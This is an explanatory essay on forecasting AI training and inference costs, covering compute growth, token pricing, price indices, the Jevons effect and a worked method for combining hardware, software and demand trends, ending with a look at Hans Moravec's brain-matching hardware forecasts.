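The slow growth of the best models' training compute may not last. By one estimate, developers were able to increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute equals it after eight months and is ten times as large four months later. From then on, each increase raises total training compute almost in proportion. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of data or practice tasks prevented it. GPT-6 Astra, released since then, led Epoch AI's capability index in September 2026, according to its *Data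 Insights*, but GPT-5 showed that a model can score higher without a larger training run.

For the next few years, a forecaster can use growth of 1.55 times a year in the compute for the best model's training run as a low case, and 5 times a year as a high case. The low case reflects a period when developers had an unusually cheap alternative to larger runs, so it is a poor central estimate.

### What the companies spend

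Anthropic's spending on compute is roughly quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is roughly tripling, according to Josh You's November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

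These totals combine research, training and service to customers. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for inference, using press reports of the company's projections. About 40% of the compute bill therefore depended on how much customers used the models. Customer demand has grown quickly, and the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). A forecaster who treated growth in Anthropic's total compute spending as growth in its training runs would mistake the cost of serving more customers for the cost of training larger models.

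Spending and compute also grow at different rates. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, a company that spends 4 times as much as the year before gets about 6 times as much compute. It gets less in a year like 2026, when the shortage raised rental prices for existing chips.

Even the companies' own plans imply slower growth. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, Epoch AI calculates that capacity would grow 2.5 times a year, down from 3 times a year between 2023 and 2025.

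### Cheaper training, more expensive answers

Users of a reasoning model pay for every token of its intermediate steps. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the benefit of the new post-training comes from these steps. Reinforcement learning makes a model somewhat better at answers of the same length and also teaches it to make good use of much longer ones.

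*How Well Does RL Scale?*, the forum version of his paper, gives an example from the first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning was such a small part of training that the extra training raised the total training cost by only about 1%. The reasoning was about 30 times as long, and the added length contributed much more to the score than the training did on its own. A forecaster who looked only at the training budget would have seen a large gain in capability at little extra cost, and would have missed the roughly 30-fold rise in the cost of delivering that capability to a user.

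Combining Ord's factor with Epoch AI's illustration shows roughly when longer answers cancel the saving in training. Suppose the new techniques save $180 million of pre-training and make answers 30 times as long. Under the Chinchilla rule, a tenfold cut in training compute also divides the number of weights by about 3.2, so each token costs about a third as much and each answer about 9.5 times as much. If an answer used to cost a tenth of a cent, it now costs nearly a cent, and the extra spending reaches $180 million after about 21 billion answers. A service that answers a billion questions a day would reach that total in three weeks, while a laboratory that needs only a million answers would keep nearly all of the saving. The two factors come from different comparisons, so these numbers don't describe any actual model.

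An AI agent's cost also depends on how many models the developer uses for a task and what they pass to each other. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) priced agents that answer questions about data. Splitting the work among several coordinated agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on how the underlying model tended to behave. Memory compaction, which shortens the record that an agent carries forward, also raised the cost, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. The choice of model mattered far more. With the basic set-up, a task cost about 150 times as much on GPT-6 Astra ($8.46) as on GLM, a Chinese model ($0.055). A forecast of an agent's cost that doesn't specify the model and the set-up can therefore be wrong by two orders of magnitude when it is published.

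### Tokens, scores and finished tasks

Reports of falling AI prices use at least three different prices. The *price per token* is what a seller charges for a unit of text. The *price for a fixed benchmark score* is the cost of running the whole benchmark on a model that reaches that score, so it also depends on how many tokens the model uses. The *price per finished task* depends, in addition, on how often the model fails and what the user spends to find and fix the failures.

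Even counting tokens correctly is not enough to get from the price per token to a bill, because sellers charge very different amounts for different tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down a coding agent's tokens and costs at the list prices of Kimi K3. The figures for its low setting, at which the model reasons least, are:

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Share of the bill |
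|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input (text the model has already processed) | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

If cached input rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the total number of tokens would rise ninefold and the bill 3.4-fold. If output rose tenfold instead, the total would rise by only a third, but the bill would rise 5.8-fold. Forecasts of agents' costs based on total token counts can therefore be too high or too low.

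The price per token can also rise while a fixed result gets cheaper. Epoch AI compared two models that solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 with little reasoning needed about 5 million in December. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell by a factor of only about 3, which implies that each token had become almost 3 times as expensive.

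The reverse happens when a buyer switches to a method that uses more tokens. Suppose a company uses a language model to fix bugs in its software. At first it pays $10 per million tokens, and the model uses 2,000 tokens per bug. A few years later the price is $1 per million, but the company has switched to an agent that uses 60,000 tokens per bug.

| | Old method, old price | Old method, new price | Agent, new price |
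|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | $1 |
| Tokens per fault | 2,000 | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost per fault | $0.02 | $0.002 | $0.06 |
| Bill for 10,000 faults | $200 | $20 | $600 |

The price per token fell tenfold but tokens per task rose thirtyfold, so the bill tripled. Someone who predicted the token price correctly but assumed the company would keep its old method would have forecast a bill of $20, a thirtieth of the real one.

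The company may still have made a good decision. Suppose the old method repaired 40% of the faults and the agent repairs 80%. The AI cost of each successful repair rises by only half, from 5 cents to 7.5 cents. If an engineer handles every remaining fault at $50 each, the average total cost per fault falls from about $30 to about $10. A forecast of the AI bill alone would show costs tripling, even though the total cost of repairing faults would fall by two thirds.

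### How fast the measured prices have moved

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest token prices available at the time. They left out models that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price, then estimated how the price of a given score changed from April 2024 to November 2025.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
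|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

The headline price fall of 5 to 10 times a year is based on these estimates. The evidence is weakest for software repair, the benchmark closest to paid work. That estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price rise.

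The rate also varies with the score. The price of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, but for the lowest scores the factor was only 1.7. New capabilities may get cheap quickly at first and then more slowly, so extending the rate for a recently reached score over many years could overestimate later price drops. Lower compute needs explain only part of the fall. Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of about a factor of 3 a year when they used only openly available models, which face more competition and so have thinner profit margins, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices.

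Over the same months, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. To find out how much of the progress came from higher spending, the researchers compared rates of improvement with and without an adjustment for the cost of running the test. On GPQA Diamond, the efficient models improved about half as fast after the adjustment. The effect was smaller on the other two benchmarks. The GPQA result suggests that higher spending accounted for some of the progress, but the seven record-holders improved at the same rate with or without the adjustment. Seven models are too few to settle the question.

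Zhu's price index fell about 40% a year at fixed capability, but that figure depends a lot on the months covered. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall. Starting the series one month later, in February 2025, reduces the yearly fall to 35%. In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, the series ended one month later and gave 52%. But Zhu had taken the last month's prices from a different source, and the price of the typical model on both lists had not changed.

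The choice of window matters even more for the price per completed task. Zhu's three series all end in July 2026 but start in different months and use slightly different methods. The price rises 36% a year in the series starting in April 2025, rises 120% a year in the one starting in September 2025, and falls 38% a year in the one starting in March 2026. The uncertainty interval for each rate includes zero. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result from his first version, and his data can't support a forecast in either direction.

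A 5- to 10-fold fall each year is a drop of 80% to 90%, far more than Zhu's 40%. The studies cover different months, and Gundlach and colleagues track the best-value models, while Zhu weights every model on sale equally. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu's method gives a sevenfold fall a year, and weighting the models by use raises it to 21-fold. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how the studies select and weight models, although the sample covers only one year and one marketplace.

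A buyer who switches whenever a cheaper model reaches the required score can reasonably plan for prices to fall fivefold over the next year, or twofold to be cautious. A buyer who stays with one model should expect almost no fall, since individual models' prices have dropped only about 7% a year. Neither estimate includes changes in the number of tokens used per task, which companies can learn only from their own monthly records.

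### Whether the cost of inference persists

Ord thinks that high inference costs will remain because other ways of improving reasoning models are running out. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On competition mathematics, using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because each tenfold increase in training compute gained about half as much as one in inference compute, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more training compute. Developers could afford such increases when reinforcement learning used almost no compute, but Ord argues that they soon won't be able to. Further gains would then require more reasoning tokens, which users pay for every time they use the model.

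In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts much of this, agreeing that harder tasks often need more steps, which add to the cost of every use. But it objects that Ord looked at models when they were new. If a complex job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the same job could cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years, at the fastest rate of decline that Epoch AI considers plausible. Prices fall because smaller models come to match larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips improve.

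The 10,000-fold estimate is also fragile. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and Ord had few points to estimate the slopes from. Epoch AI cites much smaller-scale experiments in which a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from added compute as an older one. Doubling the slope of the training curve would remove the whole difference Ord found, so the number shouldn't go into a long-range forecast.

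Epoch AI also has doubts about its own argument. Very small models may never become good general agents, and models trained on a larger model's outputs tend to be brittle. Since such models do unusually well on benchmarks, the measured price falls may exaggerate what a buyer would save on real work. Epoch AI's earlier study of token prices found that they fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, but it now considers the study poor evidence because the study doesn't account for reasoning models.

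The two sides are mostly describing different buyers. A translation agency whose quality standard stays the same can wait a year and pay much less. A software company that always wants the best available agent will pay the launch price of a new system each year, so its costs stay high even though each system gets cheaper. Scarce chips could widen the gap between these buyers. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of frontier capabilities for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller models.

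The software company also has to compare the cost with the size of the job. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take humans. In a post listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord suggests that the cost of agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates growth in cost from growth in task length, since longer tasks also cost more when humans do them. Another Redwood Research post estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their time horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost, and finds that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved.

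Dividing the AI's cost by the human working time it replaces shows whether the cost per task is rising because the AI does longer tasks or because the same amount of work costs more. If a model's time horizon rises from one hour to eight and its cost per task rises from $3 to $24, an hour's worth of work still costs $3. If the cost per task rises to $100 instead, an hour's worth costs $12.50. Redwood Research's finding fits the first case, which makes the rise in inference costs look affordable, but the 3% applies to tasks that models fail half the time. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success costs about 6% of the human price, not including the cost of checking the work.

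### Why total use rises

Total inference compute is the number of tasks multiplied by the compute per task. It can grow for three reasons, each of which affects a forecast differently.

Software may use more compute without getting better. In 1995 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was slowing down more quickly than hardware was speeding up, an observation now known as *Wirth's law*. In AI, it would mean that newer methods use more tokens on a task to produce the same result. Running the old and new methods on the same tasks and comparing both success rates and token use would show whether this is happening.

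*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* comes close to such a test by running one model at several levels of reasoning. On four of its five programming tasks, the success rate was at or near its maximum at almost every level. On one of those four, however, when the agent got only the original description of the fault, it succeeded 47% of the time with little reasoning and 99% with more. Ten more structured descriptions of the same task gave a success rate of 99.6% overall. Extra reasoning tokens can therefore be wasted on one task but essential on another, and a clearer description can sometimes replace them. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the world's AI use is waste.

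People may also use **more compute per task to get a better result**. In that case, the result gets worse when the new method has to work within the old budget. Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence of this: progress on science questions roughly halved when cost was held constant. But they compared different models, and an experiment that limited the tokens of one model would be more convincing.

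Finally, people may do more tasks because each one is cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, and economists call this the *Jevons effect*. Whether it raises total compute depends on how strongly demand responds. Suppose better software cuts the compute and the price of a task by a factor *g*, and the number of tasks then grows by *g*^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Total compute changes by

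**g^(ε − 1)**

If a new method cuts the compute per task tenfold and ε is 1.3, people do 20 times as many tasks and total compute doubles. If ε is 0.7, they do 5 times as many and total compute halves. If the price falls because chips get cheaper, the compute per task stays the same, so doing more tasks raises total compute.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the present situation a classic case of the Jevons paradox, because unit costs are falling fast while use rises faster. That pattern doesn't show that lower prices caused the extra use, because it would also appear if people were giving AI larger tasks, or if better models had attracted new users who would have paid last year's price. Good evidence would be a count of how many more tasks users gave an unchanged model after its price was cut, but sellers rarely change the price of an existing model by much.

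Based on the available figures, falling prices seem to explain only part of the growth. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled between January and August 2026, while Zhu's index showed no fall in the price of a given capability from January to July. List prices don't include discounts, and customers may have been responding late to the price falls of 2025, but improved agents are a simpler explanation.

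OpenAI's researchers are a more extreme case. Epoch AI reports that their use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. By Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate, the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about 13 a year, or about 19% a month. For falling prices alone to explain the doubling, ε would have to be above 4. It's much more likely that the agents had become useful for more of the researchers' work, or that the researchers had started giving them longer jobs.

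How long the growth lasts also depends on its cause. A company can reverse growth that comes from wasteful software by going back to a leaner set-up, and has a reason to once the bill gets large. Growth that produces better results should slow for a given job once the results are good enough, as they already were for most of the five programming tasks. Growth from the Jevons effect continues only while prices keep falling and people keep finding more tasks worth doing at the lower price. In all these cases, use can't keep doubling every month for long, since that would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year.

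## Combining hardware, software and demand in one forecast

Combining yearly rates for hardware, software and compute use takes a few lines of arithmetic. It is harder to decide which rates to include and to estimate how uncertain each one is and how long it can last.

### The procedure

1. **Write down the yearly factors.** Let *p* be the growth in price-performance, *r* the factor by which software cuts the compute needed for a fixed capability, and *u* the growth in the compute used to train the frontier system. An operating budget also needs *k*, the yearly change in compute per job, and *n*, the yearly change in the number of jobs.
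2. **Choose the factors that the question needs**, using the table below.
3. **Add their logarithms**, with a minus sign for factors that lower the cost. Multiply the sum by the number of years and add the logarithm of today's cost.
4. **Replace single values with ranges** and repeat the calculation, either at both ends of each range or by simulating thousands of random draws.
5. **Apply limits**, such as the money and electricity available.
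6. **State the date** after which nobody should use the result.

| Question | Yearly change in the logarithm of cost |
|---|---|
| Same program | −log *p* |
| Same capability | −log *p* − log *r* |
| Frontier system | log *u* − log *p* |
| A job to the standard of the day | log *k* − log *p* |
| A company's yearly bill for such jobs | log *n* + log *k* − log *p* |

In the $1 million example, *p* is 1.4, *r* is 3 and *u* is 4. Their base-10 logarithms are 0.146, 0.477 and 0.602. For the same capability, the logarithm of the cost falls by 0.146 + 0.477 = 0.623 a year, or 6.23 over ten years. It starts at 6, the logarithm of a million, and ends at −0.23, which corresponds to a cost of 59 cents.

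The frontier row leaves out *r* because *u* already counts the operations that developers use. In that row, software affects only what the run can achieve, since effective compute grows by *u* × *r*.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the future cost of an AI workload that costs $1 billion today, holding capability fixed. It multiplies a yearly gain of 1.5 times from hardware by 3 times from software and rounds the result down to 4, so the cost falls to a quarter each year. The workload would then cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. The paper calls this estimate conservative, but its software rate for running models is based on only 19 months of prices. Estimates for training models give that rate some support over longer periods.

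### Ranges on the $1 million run

Each row of the next table varies one factor. The hardware range runs from about the slow rate of the 2010s to slightly above Epoch AI's recent interval. The other rows keep *p* at 1.4.

| What stays fixed | Factor varied | Cost in 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same program | *p*, 1.2 to 1.7 | $350,000 to $690,000 | $70,000 to $400,000 | $5,000 to $160,000 |
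| Same capability, trained from scratch | *r*, 1.6 to 3 | $57,000 to $200,000 | $770 to $18,000 | $0.59 to $310 |
| Same capability, catching up with others | *r*, 2 to 50 | $200 to $130,000 | $0.0006 to $5,800 | under a trillionth of a dollar to $34 |
| Frontier system | *u*, 1.55 to 5 | $1.2 million to $13 million | $1.7 million to $580 million | $2.8 million to $340 billion |

The catch-up row uses the 80% interval from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which runs from 2 to 50 times a year. Over ten years, software progress compounds to a gain of about 1,000 at the low end and about 10¹⁷ at the high end. That range spans 14 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.5 for hardware. If the two factors are independent, the squares of these widths add, so the combined range is 14.06 orders of magnitude wide. Knowing every future chip price exactly would narrow the forecast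 by about half a percent.

Software is the largest source of uncertainty even with the narrower range for training from scratch. That range spans 2.7 orders of magnitude over ten years, and adding hardware widens it only to 3.1.

A shorter forecast is far more useful. In the catch-up row, the highest cost is about 600 times the lowest after two years and ten million times the lowest after five.

The bottom of the ten-year range is also impossible. At the 2024 rental price, $1 million bought about 7 × 10²³ useful FLOP. Dividing that by 10¹⁷ leaves seven million operations, enough to train a model with a million weights on roughly one token. The interval describes the current pace of progress, and nobody has claimed that software could improve 50 times a year for a decade. If the rate instead varied independently from year to year within the same interval, the ten-year range would be about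 4.4 orders of magnitude wide. The true width is probably between 4.4 and 14 orders of magnitude, because an error in measuring today's rate affects every year of the forecast, while the rate also changes from year to year.

### Counting the same gain twice

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has recently fallen by a factor of about 13 a year. Genewein and colleagues point out that such drops already reflect better hardware, better algorithms, more efficient serving and competition between sellers. A forecaster who multiplies 13 by a hardware rate of 1.5 therefore counts hardware gains twice and gets a factor of 19.5 a year. The predicted price is then too low by a factor of 3.4 after three years and 58 after ten.

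A forecast can also count hardware improvements twice. The compute used in training runs grows by a factor of about 4 a year, which already includes a 1.5-fold improvement in hardware and a 2.5-fold increase in investment. Multiplying by 1.5 again, and then by 3 for software, gives 18-fold annual growth in effective compute instead of 12-fold.

Running the calculation over a past period exposes whether hardware has been counted twice. If the forecast misses the known price by a factor of 1.5 after one year, 2.25 after two and 3.4 after three, it probably has been. Checking the units can catch the error earlier. Dollars per FLOP times FLOP per result gives dollars per result, so a price already in dollars per result needs no hardware term.

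### Trends that move together

A simulation that draws every factor independently will produce some futures that make little sense, such as rapid software progress after compute has stopped growing. Software progress depends partly on compute, both because some gains are scale-dependent (the *f(C)* of the earlier formulas) and because developers need compute to test new ideas.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the research link with the equation

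**dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ**

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent *β* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *λ* sets how much extra experiments help. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ ÷ β* times the growth rate of *E*. Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

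One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028, to estimate when AI systems will complete month-long tasks half the time. The slowdown moves that date from 2029 to 2033. For success 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. These delays are probably near the upper end of what is plausible, because researchers in the main model contribute to software progress only through the compute they use. Another limitation is that the supporting experiment covers only two families of AI models.

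If compute growth drops from 4.1 to 2 times a year and software progress depends on it entirely, the earlier adjustment gives effective compute growth of 3.4 times a year. A forecaster who keeps *r* at 3 would expect 6 times a year. After ten years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 270.

Linked trends can also make a forecast more certain. Buyers get more compute for the same budget when chips improve quickly, so *u* and *p* tend to rise together. In the frontier example, pairing the lowest *u* with the highest *p*, and the highest *u* with the lowest *p*, gives a ten-year range of $400,000 to $1.6 trillion. Pairing low with low and high with high narrows the range to $13 million to $48 billion. Neither range is exactly right, but both ends of the first come from unlikely combinations.

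The forecaster can find this error in a simulation by sorting the results by cost and reading the inputs behind the most extreme ones. If the cheapest results all depend on a combination of inputs that nobody could explain, the simulation needs to correlate those inputs when it draws them.

### Rates that change

Constant rates of change produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and that line eventually passes a hard limit, such as the size of the economy. The forecast may be badly wrong well before then.

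*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa's forecast of when AI will automate its own development, uses a schedule in which compute grows more slowly. Compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and a factor of 2 in 2030, and the annual factor then declines steadily to 1.25 by 2058. Starting from the $1 million run in 2026, this schedule gives roughly 1,800 times as much compute after ten years, instead of the million times as much in the original example. If hardware improved at the same rate as in that example, the frontier run would cost about $63 million instead of $36 billion.

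Software progress could also accelerate if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without growth in other inputs if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since early 2025, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that they think probably overstates the benefit. They also think the figure has been rising. A ten-year forecast should therefore include an acceleration scenario, though current evidence doesn't support making it the central one.

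### What stops the growth

Cotra's spending ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output is about $300 billion for the United States today. With *u* at 4 and *p* at 1.4, the cost of a run would rise from $100 million now to that ceiling in seven to eight years. If spending then grew only 3% a year, in line with the economy, *u* would fall to about 1.44.

**Power.** Each year, electricity use is multiplied by *u* divided by the yearly improvement in computation per watt. If that improvement is a factor of 1.4, a 300-megawatt cluster whose compute grows 4 times a year would need about 11,000 gigawatts after ten years, roughly three times the average output of all the world's power stations. Local opposition may slow construction much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three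 months of 2026.

Laboratories can't shift chips from other work to their largest training runs for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the largest run grows fivefold each year while the total grows 2.2-fold, its share rises from 10% to 100% in less than three years.

Bigger investments also take longer to produce working systems. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long projects at different levels of spending take to go from planning to deploying a model.

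| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | about 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

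Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI expects investors to increase their spending in steps, waiting for evidence of returns before each one, so longer lead times slow the growth in spending. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the accumulated delays move the date to around 2035.

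The size of this effect is uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and governments could pay for construction before investors see returns. Epoch AI considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months. OpenAI's spending has also grown faster than 2.2 times a year since then. A forecaster should therefore reduce *u* gradually rather than assume a sudden stop.

**A floor on the compute a task needs.** A model needs enough weights, and must be trained on enough text, to learn a task. Suppose a forecaster thinks the capability that costs $1 million today will always need at least 100 million weights and a billion tokens. Multiplying the product of these numbers by 6, as before, gives a minimum of 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Better software could then reduce today's 7 × 10²³ FLOP by a factor of about a million at most. If software reduced the compute needed by a factor of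 50 each year, it would reach this limit in about three and a half years. At a factor of 3 each year, it would take more than twelve years.

The parts of a system that nobody can improve also limit how far its compute needs can fall. If two steps each take half the compute and researchers cut one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, so it can improve at most twofold.

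Nobody has measured the floor for a useful language capability, so Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* draws the maximum software gain from a wide distribution, with a default range taken from an internal poll. It slows progress to zero as the gain approaches that maximum. This gradual slowdown is better than an abrupt stop, but the maximum is still a guess.

### Allowing for a method that no trend contains

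A trend fitted to past software cannot describe a method that nobody has invented yet, so a forecaster can add scenarios in which one appears or estimate the probability of one appearing each year.

Scenarios are most useful when a new method would change the decision. The company in the bug-fixing example would have paid $20 with its old method, but paid $600 after switching to an agent. Before the agent existed, a planner could have budgeted for $20 and checked whether the company could afford thirty times as much.

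Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that such a method arrives and the company adopts it. The chance that this has happened after *t* years is 1 − 0.9ᵗ, or 19% after two years, 41% after five and 65% after ten. If the two bills are for year five, the company has a 59% chance of paying $20 and a 41% chance of paying $600. The average is $258, which the company won't pay in either case, so the forecast should report both outcomes.

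The 10% annual chance is a judgement. Counting transformers and reasoning models as the two major changes since 2012 would suggest about 14% a year, but a different definition of "major" would give a different rate. The chance of a major change within five years is 23% at a rate of 5% a year and 67% at 20%.

Adding a term for new methods can also double count progress, because historical software rates already include earlier inventions. For instance, the 2024 language-model study's rate of 2.7 times a year includes a sevenfold gain from the Transformer. Spread over the study's eleven years, that gain is a factor of about 1.2 a year, and removing it leaves about 2.3. Adding a 10% yearly chance of another sevenfold gain brings the average back to 2.7. The central forecast stays the same, but it now reflects that progress may come in jumps.

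### How recent models treat software

Tom Davidson's framework for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, simulates the research that improves software, but Davidson assumes that developers will keep improving current machine-learning methods rather than discover a new paradigm.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further in modelling the causes of software progress. In the model, progress depends on coding work, compute for experiments, and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. AI systems gradually contribute more of the coding and the taste. This speeds up progress, but new ideas also become harder to find and the growth of compute and staff slows.

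These details changed the forecast considerably. One version of the group's previous model, run with its median settings, predicted that AI would match a top company's best programmers in January 2027. The new model predicts December 2031. Diminishing returns and a smaller benefit from early AI assistance account for about two years of the difference. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for one year, the need for compute to run experiments accounts for another, and revised parameters account for the rest.

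The model also links some uncertain inputs. The group assumed that if AI improves quickly at coding, it will probably improve quickly at research taste too. Research feedback is at least as strong as in the old model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach the programming milestone in 2027. Drawing these inputs independently would have hidden part of this connection.

The model has no separate term for data and assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, moved his own median date for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of this assumption and partly to allow for unknown mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer, raises the possibility of modelling new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope.

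METR's model reduces the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters to eight. Software efficiency *S* grows according to

**dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)**

*L* is the number of human researchers, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and *C* is compute. As *f* rises, the same researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set the returns to labour and compute, and *β* determines how fast further improvements get harder.

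Kwa starts with software improving by a factor of 5 a year in January 2026 and finds a total gain of 10³ to 10⁸ by 2035, although his introduction gives 10⁷ as the upper end. A gain of 10³ to 10⁸ over nine years averages a factor of 2.2 to 7.7 a year. The results depend most on *β* and on how quickly better AI leads to more automation. He doubts that anyone can test the model on data from before 2026, because AI had automated little research before 2025.

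Both models forecast the automation of AI research, not the cost of a fixed capability. Dividing the cost of the $1 million run by Kwa's 10⁸ would be a mistake, because his *S* describes frontier developers with growing budgets and can exceed what is possible for one modest capability. A cost forecaster can still use the falling growth rates for compute and staff, the diminishing returns and the correlated draws.

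### Setting the date

The expiry date should be the earliest date at which the forecast fails one of four tests.

- **The trend's record.** The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far.
- **The limits.** The date when spending, power or software gains would first reach a ceiling.
- **Replacement.** The date when the chance of a new method passes 50%, which is 6.6 years at 10% a year.
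- **Usefulness.** The date when the range becomes too wide for the decision.

In the $1 million example, the usefulness test is the strictest for a buyer who can tolerate a tenfold range. If software progress is between 1.6 and 3 times a year, the range reaches tenfold after 3.7 years, so a forecast made at the end of 2026 expires in the middle of 2030. If the forecast is about catching up with an existing capability, the rate is between 2 and 50 times a year, and the forecast expires in less than nine months.

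## Checking the method against earlier forecasts

Once a forecast has expired, a forecaster can use it to test the method behind it. Comparing only the predicted date with the real one wastes most of the evidence, since two wrong inputs can cancel out and one wrong input can spoil a model that got everything else right. A fairer test takes four steps:

1. Recover the inputs, their units and the rule that combined them.
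2. Recalculate the original answer. If the result doesn't match, an input is missing.
3. Replace one input at a time with what happened, keep the others as they were, and see how far the answer moves.
4. Check what evidence the forecaster could have had at the time.

Some inputs to a forecast can never be checked against a true value. For example, nobody has measured how much computation a human brain does. We can test how strongly a predicted date depends on that number, but not whose estimate of it is right.

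### Hardware to match a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec spent three decades forecasting when computers would match the human brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. He then extrapolated the historical fall in computing costs and predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach that speed in the 2020s.

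He picked $1,000 for economic reasons. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to replace one person.

Moravec based his forecast on hardware because of what he had seen in his own field. Programs that read printed text became good in the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 million instructions a second. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples followed at 100 million. Robot vision had progressed in similar steps. He concluded that AI software improves as quickly as researchers get faster machines, so he did not forecast software separately.

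His forecasts changed a good deal over the years, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes.

| When he made it | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project costing a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
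| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

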